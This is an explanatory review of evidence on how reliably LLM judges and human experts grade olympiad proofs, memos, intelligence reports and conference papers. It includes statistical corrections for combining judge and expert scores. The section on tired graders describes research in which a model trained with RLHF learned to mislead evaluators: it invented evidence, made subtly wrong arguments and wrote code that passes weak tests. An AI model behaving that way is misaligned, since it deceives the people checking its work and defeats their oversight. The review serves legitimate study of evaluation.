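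Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 90 of its own solutions to problems that countries had proposed for the IMO, and solutions by a range of models to two 2025 olympiads. In a single pass without a reference, it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well but almost never gave a score below 3. On the 2025 olympiads, its score was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time, compared with 56% if every solution had been given the most common mark.

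RefGrader splits the job into five steps:

1. Group the known solutions to a problem by their approach.
2. Find the group closest to the solution being graded.
3. Break that approach into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide the seven points among those steps.
5. Look for errors and contradictions with the reference, then award the points.

Providing the closest reference solution without a point scheme raised weighted kappa on the 2025 olympiads only from 0.36 to 0.42. A version of the full procedure that gives points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference reached 0.73. On the other set, the three figures were 0.43, 0.55 and 0.71. As in ProofBench, most of the gain came from stating in advance how many points each part of the argument would earn.

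### Errors planted in good proofs

The solutions in those datasets contain whatever mistakes the models happened to make. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted the errors in their dataset, Trojan-Bench, released in October 2026. They started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, picked a target mark at random, and added errors to bring the proof down to that mark. Logical gaps are the most common defect in the resulting 48 solutions (27 cases), followed by misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12).

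Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions. They gave the same mark to 58% and came within one point on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. They then discussed and settled each disagreement, and the researchers compared 20 models with the agreed marks.

The table below covers eight of the models. Each score is the average of 16 runs. "Aids" means the reference solution and marking scheme together, and a positive gap means the model was too generous.

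| Grader | Kappa with aids | Kappa without | Gap with aids | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
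| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

The best model result was 0.69 with the aids and 0.53 without them, compared with 0.76 for the experts. With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 0.53 is less likely to be. The newest of the 20 models dates from April 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

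Planted errors seem to be much harder to grade than spontaneous ones. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B with its "thinking" mode off and gave it a reference solution and marking scheme. It had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench, where errors are spontaneous, and 0.36 on Trojan-Bench, where they are planted. The two datasets also differ in their problems and in the spread of marks, so the type of error may not be the only cause of the gap.

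The marking scheme made o3 less generous on ProofBench, but it made most models more generous on Trojan-Bench, and it lowered GPT-5-mini's agreement with the experts. The models were probably more generous on Trojan-Bench because a damaged reference solution keeps its original outline and still cites the right theorems, so it appears to satisfy the scheme line by line.

One problem asks for a way to share a ring of cupcakes among people who value them differently. The reference proof uses Hall's theorem to match people with groups of neighbouring cupcakes. A damaged version, which the experts gave 0, matches people with single cupcakes instead, and everything after that step fails. Without the aids, the model Kimi-K2.5 listed six major problems and gave the damaged proof an average of 0.69. With them, it awarded the full 7 points in all 16 attempts and called the faulty construction "a viable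 reformulation".

### What repeated grading can fix

Repeated runs helped only modestly in these studies, since they can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Using five runs instead of one lowered o3's average error on ProofBench from 0.98 to 0.93. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit for most versions of their grader. On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in nearly every run for most solutions, and a majority vote over 16 runs was no better than a single run.

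Ospanov and colleagues therefore tried to make the runs differ in substance. For each mark from 0 to 7, their MABGrader asks the model to write the best case for that mark. The same model then rates how fair each case is, and the procedure decides which case to rate again by treating the choice as a "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. In each round, it picks the mark with the highest value of

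average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t ÷ N),

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the model has rated that mark, and c is a constant, here 0.25. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so the procedure returns to them before settling on a winner.

Gemini 3 Pro gave another zero-mark solution to the cupcake problem an average of 5.25 under ordinary grading. It deducted points for the faulty definition but gave full credit to the later steps that depended on that definition. When the model had to argue for a mark of 0, its argument was that Hall's theorem was meaningless with the wrong definition, and MABGrader's final mark was 0.

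The researchers report that MABGrader improved weighted kappa over ProofGrader's prompt with 16 votes by an average of 26.4% across four models. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5, but it stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four. That model's kappa was slightly higher, at 0.69, when the researchers averaged 16 ordinary marks instead.

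Some of the gain may come from MABGrader's built-in strictness, since it resolves ties in favour of the lower mark. In one example, the experts gave a proof 5 because they considered an index error a real flaw. Gemini 3 Pro treated the error as a typo and gave the proof 7 in all 16 ordinary runs. When it argued for each mark in turn, it rated the cases for 5 and 7 as equally fair, and MABGrader chose 5 only because of the tie rule. This rule helps with models that are too generous, but is less useful for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already too strict.

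### How serious is a gap?

Whether an error is a slip or a flaw depends partly on what the reader expects the author to spell out. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Help*, using 30 students' answers to a hard proof question from a university course on economics and computing. The question had five parts, each building on the last. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, each graded every answer by choosing items from a rubric.

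On the quality of the solution, the graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same item 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. All three agreed almost perfectly on the first part. On the last part, the two groups of assistants agreed 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only 33.3% of the time.

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The model instead often disagreed with the assistants because it treated a real mistake as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip and for using a different approach from the instructor's. In Toulmin's terms, the skipped steps are unstated warrants, and the assistants knew which ones the course took for granted.

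The difference in training between the two groups of assistants mattered little here, perhaps because both knew the course's conventions. Mahinpei and colleagues had no independent answer key, so the figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The study also covers only one question and one early-2025 model. Still, it shows that the same grading habit can suit one task and not another. A model that insists on every step would catch gaps in an olympiad proof, which demands rigour, but would be too harsh on coursework.

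The model's comments were better received than its marks. Thirteen other assistants ranked anonymous feedback on the answers. Where both human graders had also left comments, the assistants put the model's first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option. They liked the detail in its feedback when a proof had major errors, but found the feedback too long when the proof was largely correct. Such a model may therefore be more useful for finding possible faults than for deciding how many points to deduct for each.

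### Analyses without a reference solution

A policy memo on a new question has no reference solution, so the best guide to how well graders would do is how well they graded proofs without one. The most encouraging of these results is that GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as experts at judging whether proofs were correct. But most memos support their conclusions without proving them, so grading them is closer to giving partial credit, and models were much worse at that without help.

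Competition proofs are also easier to grade than memos. The statement to be proved is true and the premises are settled, so the grader only has to check the steps in between. Careful memos can reach opposite recommendations because they weigh the evidence differently, while all valid proofs of a statement reach the same result. A reference memo would therefore be less useful to a grader than a reference proof, and even with proofs, graders tend to mark down correct answers that depart from the reference.

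A marking scheme may carry over better, because an expert can write one from the question alone. For the incident memo, a scheme could cap the total at a low mark if the conclusion relies on the raw number of incidents. The cap would prevent points for accuracy and layout from making up for a failure in the memo's essential step.

Someone still has to foresee that step. MABGrader can't run without a reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good marking scheme without one as an open problem. They suggest that a model could first outline the proof it expects and then grade against the outline. If a model graded a memo this way, the outline would contain the model's own mistakes. For example, if the model assumed that the system with more incidents was less safe, its marking scheme would give the memo credit for making the same assumption.

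## How reliable expert graders are

Studies of LLM judges usually treat experts' scores as the right answers. That works for competition proofs, where two experts gave the same right-or-wrong verdict about 90% of the time. Experts agree much less about reports, memos and research papers, and when an LLM judge disagrees with an expert about these, the expert may be wrong. In the *DeepFact* study, experts correctly labelled only 60.8% of the hidden factual claims, even though these had known answers.

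### Why experts disagree

Suppose two engineers pass the incident memo for different reasons and a third fails it. One of the two overlooked the sentence saying that the new system handled 90% of the requests. The other saw it but took "less safe" to mean "involved in more incidents", so on his reading the conclusion follows.

Engineers can also disagree about the corrected memo, which says that last year's record is some evidence that the new system is safer. If the two systems were equally safe, the new one would have a record this good about 11% of the time. One engineer might call that some evidence, while another might not count anything above 5%. Neither has missed anything in the memo, but they apply different standards of evidence.

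Discussion should correct an oversight, because graders have little to argue about once someone points to the request figure. It can often settle a difference in reading, since graders can ask the author what a phrase meant or agree to score one reading. It can't remove a difference in standards in the same way. The engineers could agree to use 5%, but that would be a convention, and another pair could just as reasonably agree on 15%.

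### One grader or fifteen

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to adopt written standards for good analysis. A government office turned these standards into a detailed rubric. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people applying the rubric reach the same scores.

Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. All had marked essays and either held or were studying for a research degree in the humanities. They used eight criteria, including whether a report explains its uncertainty, considers alternatives and argues clearly and logically. Before starting, the raters spent two hours grading sample reports in small groups and settling differences over what the criteria meant. They then worked alone, under supervision, for four days.

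The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual conventions. Most of the variation in one person's scores therefore came from the rater, despite the training.

Averaging several raters helps, and a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 predicts by how much. Treat each score as the sum of a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to one rater. If one rater's reliability is r, the shared part makes up r of the variance and the individual part makes up 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the reliability of the average is

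r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, the mean of five raters reaches

5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 ÷ 2.6 = 0.77.

Five more raters would raise it only to 0.87. The formula fits the intelligence reports well:

| Raters averaged | Measured reliability | Spearman-Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | (starting value) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
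| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report, and more may be necessary for real intelligence reports, which are harder to judge than these self-contained exercises. The raters were very inconsistent in judging whether a report used visual material effectively. Dropping that criterion from the rubric raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more raters. Rubrics made a similar difference to the annotators in the *ReportLogic* study.

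### Errors that graders share

The raters' comments suggest that some of their agreement was on the wrong things. One felt that the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another complained that a report could score highly without addressing the question. If all 15 raters gave credit for headings because the rubric required it, their agreement would raise the measured reliability.

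Suppose, hypothetically, that one rater's reliability is 0.4 and that a quarter of this comes from raters' shared liking for headings, which has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. Quality then explains 30% of the variance in one rater's scores.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.87 |

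Averaging scores from several raters cancels out their individual quirks, but not their shared preference for headings, which biases all their scores in the same direction. With enough raters, the average becomes almost perfectly repeatable but still overrates analyses that use headings.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the intelligence community adopted its standards for analysis on the authority of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether they work, and that some could be making analysis worse. If a panel of graders applied one of those harmful standards consistently, their consistency would make the mistake harder to notice.

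Disagreement can even be useful when graders will make mistakes anyway. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of two committees that agree perfectly but choose badly because both select papers by the number of references. If errors vary instead, no one kind of paper loses out every time.

### Two committees and the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence tested real committees when they chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning research. They sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the reviewers, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

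| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Different reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, and many papers were borderline. The senior reviewer in charge of each paper could mark a decision as a close call. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting close calls as disagreements, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

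They also showed both sets of reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Seeing the other committee's reviews rarely changed their minds, though those who responded may have been more diligent than the rest.

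The committees' comments show that sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. In other cases, both knew about a limitation but disagreed about how much it mattered. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a committee did not guarantee that it was right.

These decisions also depend on novelty and importance, so they overstate how much experts would disagree about validity alone. But criticism of methods can be unreliable too. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which journals received papers they had already published. Nine went through review unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

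A much larger comparison avoids the cut-off. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to calculate how often two reviewers rank a pair of papers in the same order. They do so 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If one paper in each pair is truly better and reviewers make independent errors, they would agree this often if each picked the better paper about 73% of the time.

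Later citations give a rough check on reviewers' accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later for papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, but higher scores were associated with more citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones. However, citations measure influence, and an influential paper can contain a bad inference.

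### Reliability depends on what is being graded

Reliability can fall without graders becoming less careful. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied pre-discussion reviews for ICLR, another machine learning conference. They estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027.

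The variance among reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so reviewers did not start to disagree more, at least up to 2025. But the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers stood out. Disagreement between reviewers therefore made it harder than before to tell papers apart by their ratings.

If several strong AI models write similar reports, experts will seem less reliable than they would with a mixture of good and bad reports. Adding some obviously weak reports to a study can raise its agreement figures without improving the experts' judgment.

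### What discussion changes

At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors answered the reviews and reviewers discussed the papers. Reviewers may have corrected each other's oversights or simply shifted towards each other's opinions.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the second possibility by changing the simulated ratings in the same pattern as the real ones, without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of chosen papers that ranked among the best 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Nearly all the real changes were increases, mostly by reviewers who had rated a paper lower than their colleagues did. Because the number of places was fixed, each paper that gained a place this way displaced another.

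The simulation shows that agreement can double, or nearly double, while the decisions get worse. However, "quality" in the simulation means whatever reviewers have in common, so it could include shared mistakes. The simulation also can't show how often real authors cleared up a genuine misunderstanding.

Comparing groups that discuss the same paper separately is a better test of whether discussion leads people towards the right answer. If it does, the groups should agree more after discussion. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

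The 2014 experiment contains a similar hint. After correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in scores reflected something reviewers shared about a paper and half was individual opinion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average scores of two three-person committees should then correlate at 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One explanation is that reviewers influenced others on the same committee. Huang (2026) warns in *The Review Lottery* that when such influence makes scores converge, statistical models of reviewing count the agreement as information about the paper, which makes decisions look more repeatable than they are.

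Huang also cites a large randomised trial that found no evidence that whoever opens a discussion has an outsized influence on the result. Reviewers may therefore converge because they each adjust a little, rather than because one of them dominates.

Graders can guard against this by changing a score only when someone gives them a reason. Cooper and colleagues gave this instruction to the raters of the philosophical critiques in their study. If a second group had discussed the same critiques separately, the results would have shown whether the raters' final scores were more accurate or only more alike.

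### Asking for a preference or for a specific judgment

Experts' answers also depend on what researchers ask them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems write long, cited answers to computer science questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each answer on four measures: coverage (the share of necessary points that the answer makes), relevance (the share of its paragraphs that address the question), citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support). None of the four assesses logical validity, but the study shows what can go wrong when researchers use expert preferences to test a judge.

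Five experts ranked reports in groups of three, taking 45 to 50 minutes per group. Two experts ranked each group and agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. A more lenient treatment of ties raised agreement to 82.9%, so many of the disagreements were about whether two reports differed at all.

The benchmark's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of the pairs where the experts agreed with each other. Rerunning the scoring with other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, gave between 51.5% and 57.1%. Agreement between the judge and an expert was therefore about as low as agreement between two experts in this study.

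In a second part of the study, experts gave a preference and also rated each measure separately. "Near-experts" chose existing questions in or near their field, while "deep experts" wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows how often the LLM judge's scores agreed with the experts' preferences and with their ratings of the same measure.

| LLM judge's score | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating | Deep experts' preference | Deep experts' rating |
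|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The automatic coverage score barely agrees with experts' preferences between reports, but it agrees much more closely with their ratings of coverage itself. A study testing whether a judge can detect bad inferences should therefore ask experts whether each conclusion follows, rather than which report they prefer.

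The judge's overall score agreed more with near-experts than with deep experts, by about eight points. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can imitate a general researcher but not a specialist. The evidence for this is weak. The two groups made only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups also judged different questions, and on relevance the judge agreed more with the deep experts.

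In a follow-up test, the researchers showed experts the judge's reasons for relevance verdicts the experts had disagreed with. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the near-experts were correcting their mistakes or giving in to a plausible explanation.

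The experts also applied different personal standards. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. Averaging their rankings would mix two ideas of a good report, and the result may not match what any particular reader wants.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat agreement among human graders as the most that a model could achieve. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to assess GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model. The human scores come from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. The experts rate each paper from 0 to 100 relative to other serious research in its area. GPT-5 Pro received the same rubric and rated 45 of the papers in a single pass.

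The first column below shows the rank correlation between pairs of human evaluators. The second shows the correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the average human rating.

| Criterion | Two humans | GPT-5 Pro and human average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
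| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. Each paper had 1.9 evaluators on average. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this with the Spearman-Brown formula, which lowers GPT-5 Pro's overall correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the correlation between two humans. Both figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the human correlation is 0.13 to 0.66, and another calculation in the same paper puts that correlation at 0.38.

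The same correction lowers GPT-5 Pro's correlation on logic and communication to about 0.22, so the model again roughly matches an extra human evaluator. But the humans agreed so little on this criterion that matching them is a modest achievement. They may have disagreed partly because the criterion combines two qualities, so an evaluator who cares about clear writing and one who cares about valid steps could give the same paper very different scores. GPT-5 Pro's ratings on this criterion were also 9.6 points higher than the humans' on average.

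Human agreement isn't a ceiling either, because a much better grader could exceed it. When two people's ratings correlate at 0.23, each contains a lot of individual noise. A judge with no noise, who rated exactly what the evaluators have in common, would correlate with one evaluator at the square root of 0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5 Pro's 0.22 is less than half of that. Matching human agreement would therefore show only that a model could stand in for one more evaluator.

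### Tired graders and persuasive mistakes

Graders who run short of time may become more generous. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, with higher scores and lower stated confidence. The late reviewers may have been rushed or tired, but people who miss deadlines may also review differently from others.

Time limits matter more when a text is wrong but convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people are likely to approve. In one task, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

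After training, the model was no better at the task, but people believed it more. With one version of the training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, that share rose by 18.3 points. The model learned to invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle causal errors. Its programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

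Adding more graders would not have solved this problem, because a majority vote improves on individual judgment only when the individual graders are right more than half the time. If each grader has a 65% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of five independent graders will approve it about 76% of the time.

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training causes the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model, which predicted human approval, wasn't given the passages. The model being trained could therefore still learn to sound convincing but had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

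Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. Cutting the passages again lowered accuracy to near chance, but the original problem did not return, so missing text was not its only cause. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often have limited information too.

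The critique weakens the claim about training more than the evidence about human evaluators. The evaluators had the passages and still approved most of the wrong answers the model gave after training. But they had only three minutes, and a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, takes about 15 minutes to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unclear how often specialists with enough time to read everything would accept such arguments.

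## What each kind of grading costs, and how to combine them

Having specialists read every analysis carefully is expensive. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed 5 to 15 minutes for each short philosophical critique, and the computer scientists who ranked research reports spent 45 to 50 minutes on every three reports. If an expert paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on each analysis, grading 10,000 analyses costs $300,000. LLM judges cost from less than a cent for a short essay to about a dollar for a long report. How much expert reading they can replace depends on how often they are wrong and on what the scores are for.

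### RAND's comparison of automated graders

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared several ways of prompting a language model to grade. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods:

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the task, the rubric and the text, and the model returns a score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, decision procedures and examples.
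- List of items: the model answers yes or no to each item in the rubric separately, and software adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software sets their weights.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the wording that produces the smallest grading errors.

Expert-graded texts were scarce, so the researchers set the weights and optimised the prompts on practice examples that GPT-4.1 wrote and another model checked.

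They then tested the methods on four datasets that experts had graded: 235 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. The table shows the average difference between the scores from GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

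| Grader | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| Baseline model | 28.6 | 34.6 | – | 12.9 |
| Non-expert people | 15.9 | – | 18.7 | – |

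With GPT-4.1, the single rubric had the smallest error on three datasets and nearly the smallest on the essays. The four other models, from 2024 and 2025, showed a similar pattern with some exceptions. One exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% with the list of items.

The study's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error on the DNA orders and harmful requests by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline models, not with people. The baselines were GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. They used the same single rubric, so the gain shows the advantage of a stronger model. The evidence for simple prompting comes from the other rows of the table.

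Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimisation fitted the practice examples too closely, and that metaprompting may add noise. After metaprompting, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on the harmful requests. The rewritten rubric may have led them to favour one score regardless of the response.

A "single rubric" can still be detailed. The biology rubrics came from specialists and had up to 22 items per question. The results are therefore evidence against letting a model rewrite a good rubric, but not against giving it a detailed one. They fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that judges agreed less with people after a model expanded the criteria.

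### What the cost figures compare

| Grader | 47 school essays | 48 biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| One non-expert at $60 an hour | $300, 5 hours | $240, 4 hours |
| One non-expert at about $16 an hour | $80 | $64 |
| GPT-4.1 with a single rubric | $0.19, 10 seconds | $0.16, 16 seconds |

At the rate RAND paid its non-experts, GPT-4.1 cost about 1,500 times less. At the lower rate, based on a crowd-work platform, it cost about 400 times less. (Dev and colleagues give 726 for the essays, but their own prices imply about 420.)

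Very few non-experts took part in this comparison. Three administrative assistants each graded a different set of 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, after adjusting for differences between individual graders. The biology difference was not statistically significant, and the essay sample was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. Dev and colleagues call this part of the study a preliminary pilot.

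The study is also limited as evidence about validity, because neither grading task required people to decide whether the conclusion of a long professional analysis followed. The essay graders scored the overall effectiveness of school students' writing, and the biology graders looked for listed items. The results support replacing untrained people with a language model for ordinary rubric grading, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could replace a specialist who can find a bad warrant.

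The cost figures also leave out what it costs to get the expert scores needed to check the judge's accuracy. Evaluators can use the same scores to correct the judge's results.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An evaluator can estimate what share of a large set of analyses is valid by combining many automated verdicts with a few expert ones, which are used to correct for the automated grader's errors. Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version for machine-learning predictions.

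Suppose an LLM judge scores 10,000 analyses and rates 70% valid. The judge and an expert also both score a separate random sample of 300 from the same source. They agree on 78% of these, with the same pattern of verdicts as in the earlier kappa example.

| | Expert: valid | Expert: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 159 | 51 | 210 |
| Judge: not valid | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 174 | 126 | 300 |

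The judge passed 70% of the sample and the expert 58%, so the judge was 12 points too generous. The correction subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the large set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the 10,000 − (judge's rate on the 300 − expert's rate on the 300)
= 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.58) = 0.58.

The expert's 300 verdicts give an estimate of 58% on their own. The judge's verdicts make that estimate more precise because they can show whether the sample was unusual. If the judge had passed 73% of the 10,000 but still 70% of the 300, the sample would probably be slightly worse than the rest, and the corrected rate would be 61%.

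The 95% confidence interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(D ÷ 300 + J ÷ 10,000).

Here D is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the expert's, counting "valid" as 1 and "not valid" as 0, and J is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The judge and the expert disagree on 22% of analyses, and their average verdicts differ by 0.12, so D = 0.22 − 0.12² = 0.206, while J = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The interval is 58% plus or minus 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 points for the expert's sample alone. Without a judge, an expert would have to label about 345 analyses to match that precision, so the 10,000 automated verdicts save the expert about 45 labels.

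This simple correction relies on the judge too heavily. A better one gives the judge's information a weight, w:

corrected rate = expert's rate on the 300 + w × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 300).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The best weight depends on the covariance between the two sets of verdicts, which is the share of analyses that both call valid minus the share expected by chance: 0.53 − 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.124. Then

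w = 0.124 ÷ ((1 + 300 ÷ 10,000) × 0.21) = 0.57.

With this weight, the 300 expert labels are worth about 424, and the interval narrows to plus or minus 4.7 points.

At $30 each, 124 more expert labels would cost $3,720. If the judge were as cheap as GPT-4.1 was on school essays, scoring 10,000 analyses would cost about $40, so using it would clearly save money. If it cost $0.50 to $1.00 per report, as the *DEER* evaluation did, the same scoring would cost $5,000 to $10,000, more than the expert labels. Scoring only 2,000 analyses would cost a fifth as much and still add the equivalent of 106 expert labels.

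### The limit on what a judge can save

More automated scores soon stop helping. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that no unbiased correction of yes-or-no verdicts can multiply the value of randomly sampled expert labels by more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, ρ is 0.55 and the limit is 1.43. Even with millions of automated verdicts, the 300 expert labels could never be worth more than 429.

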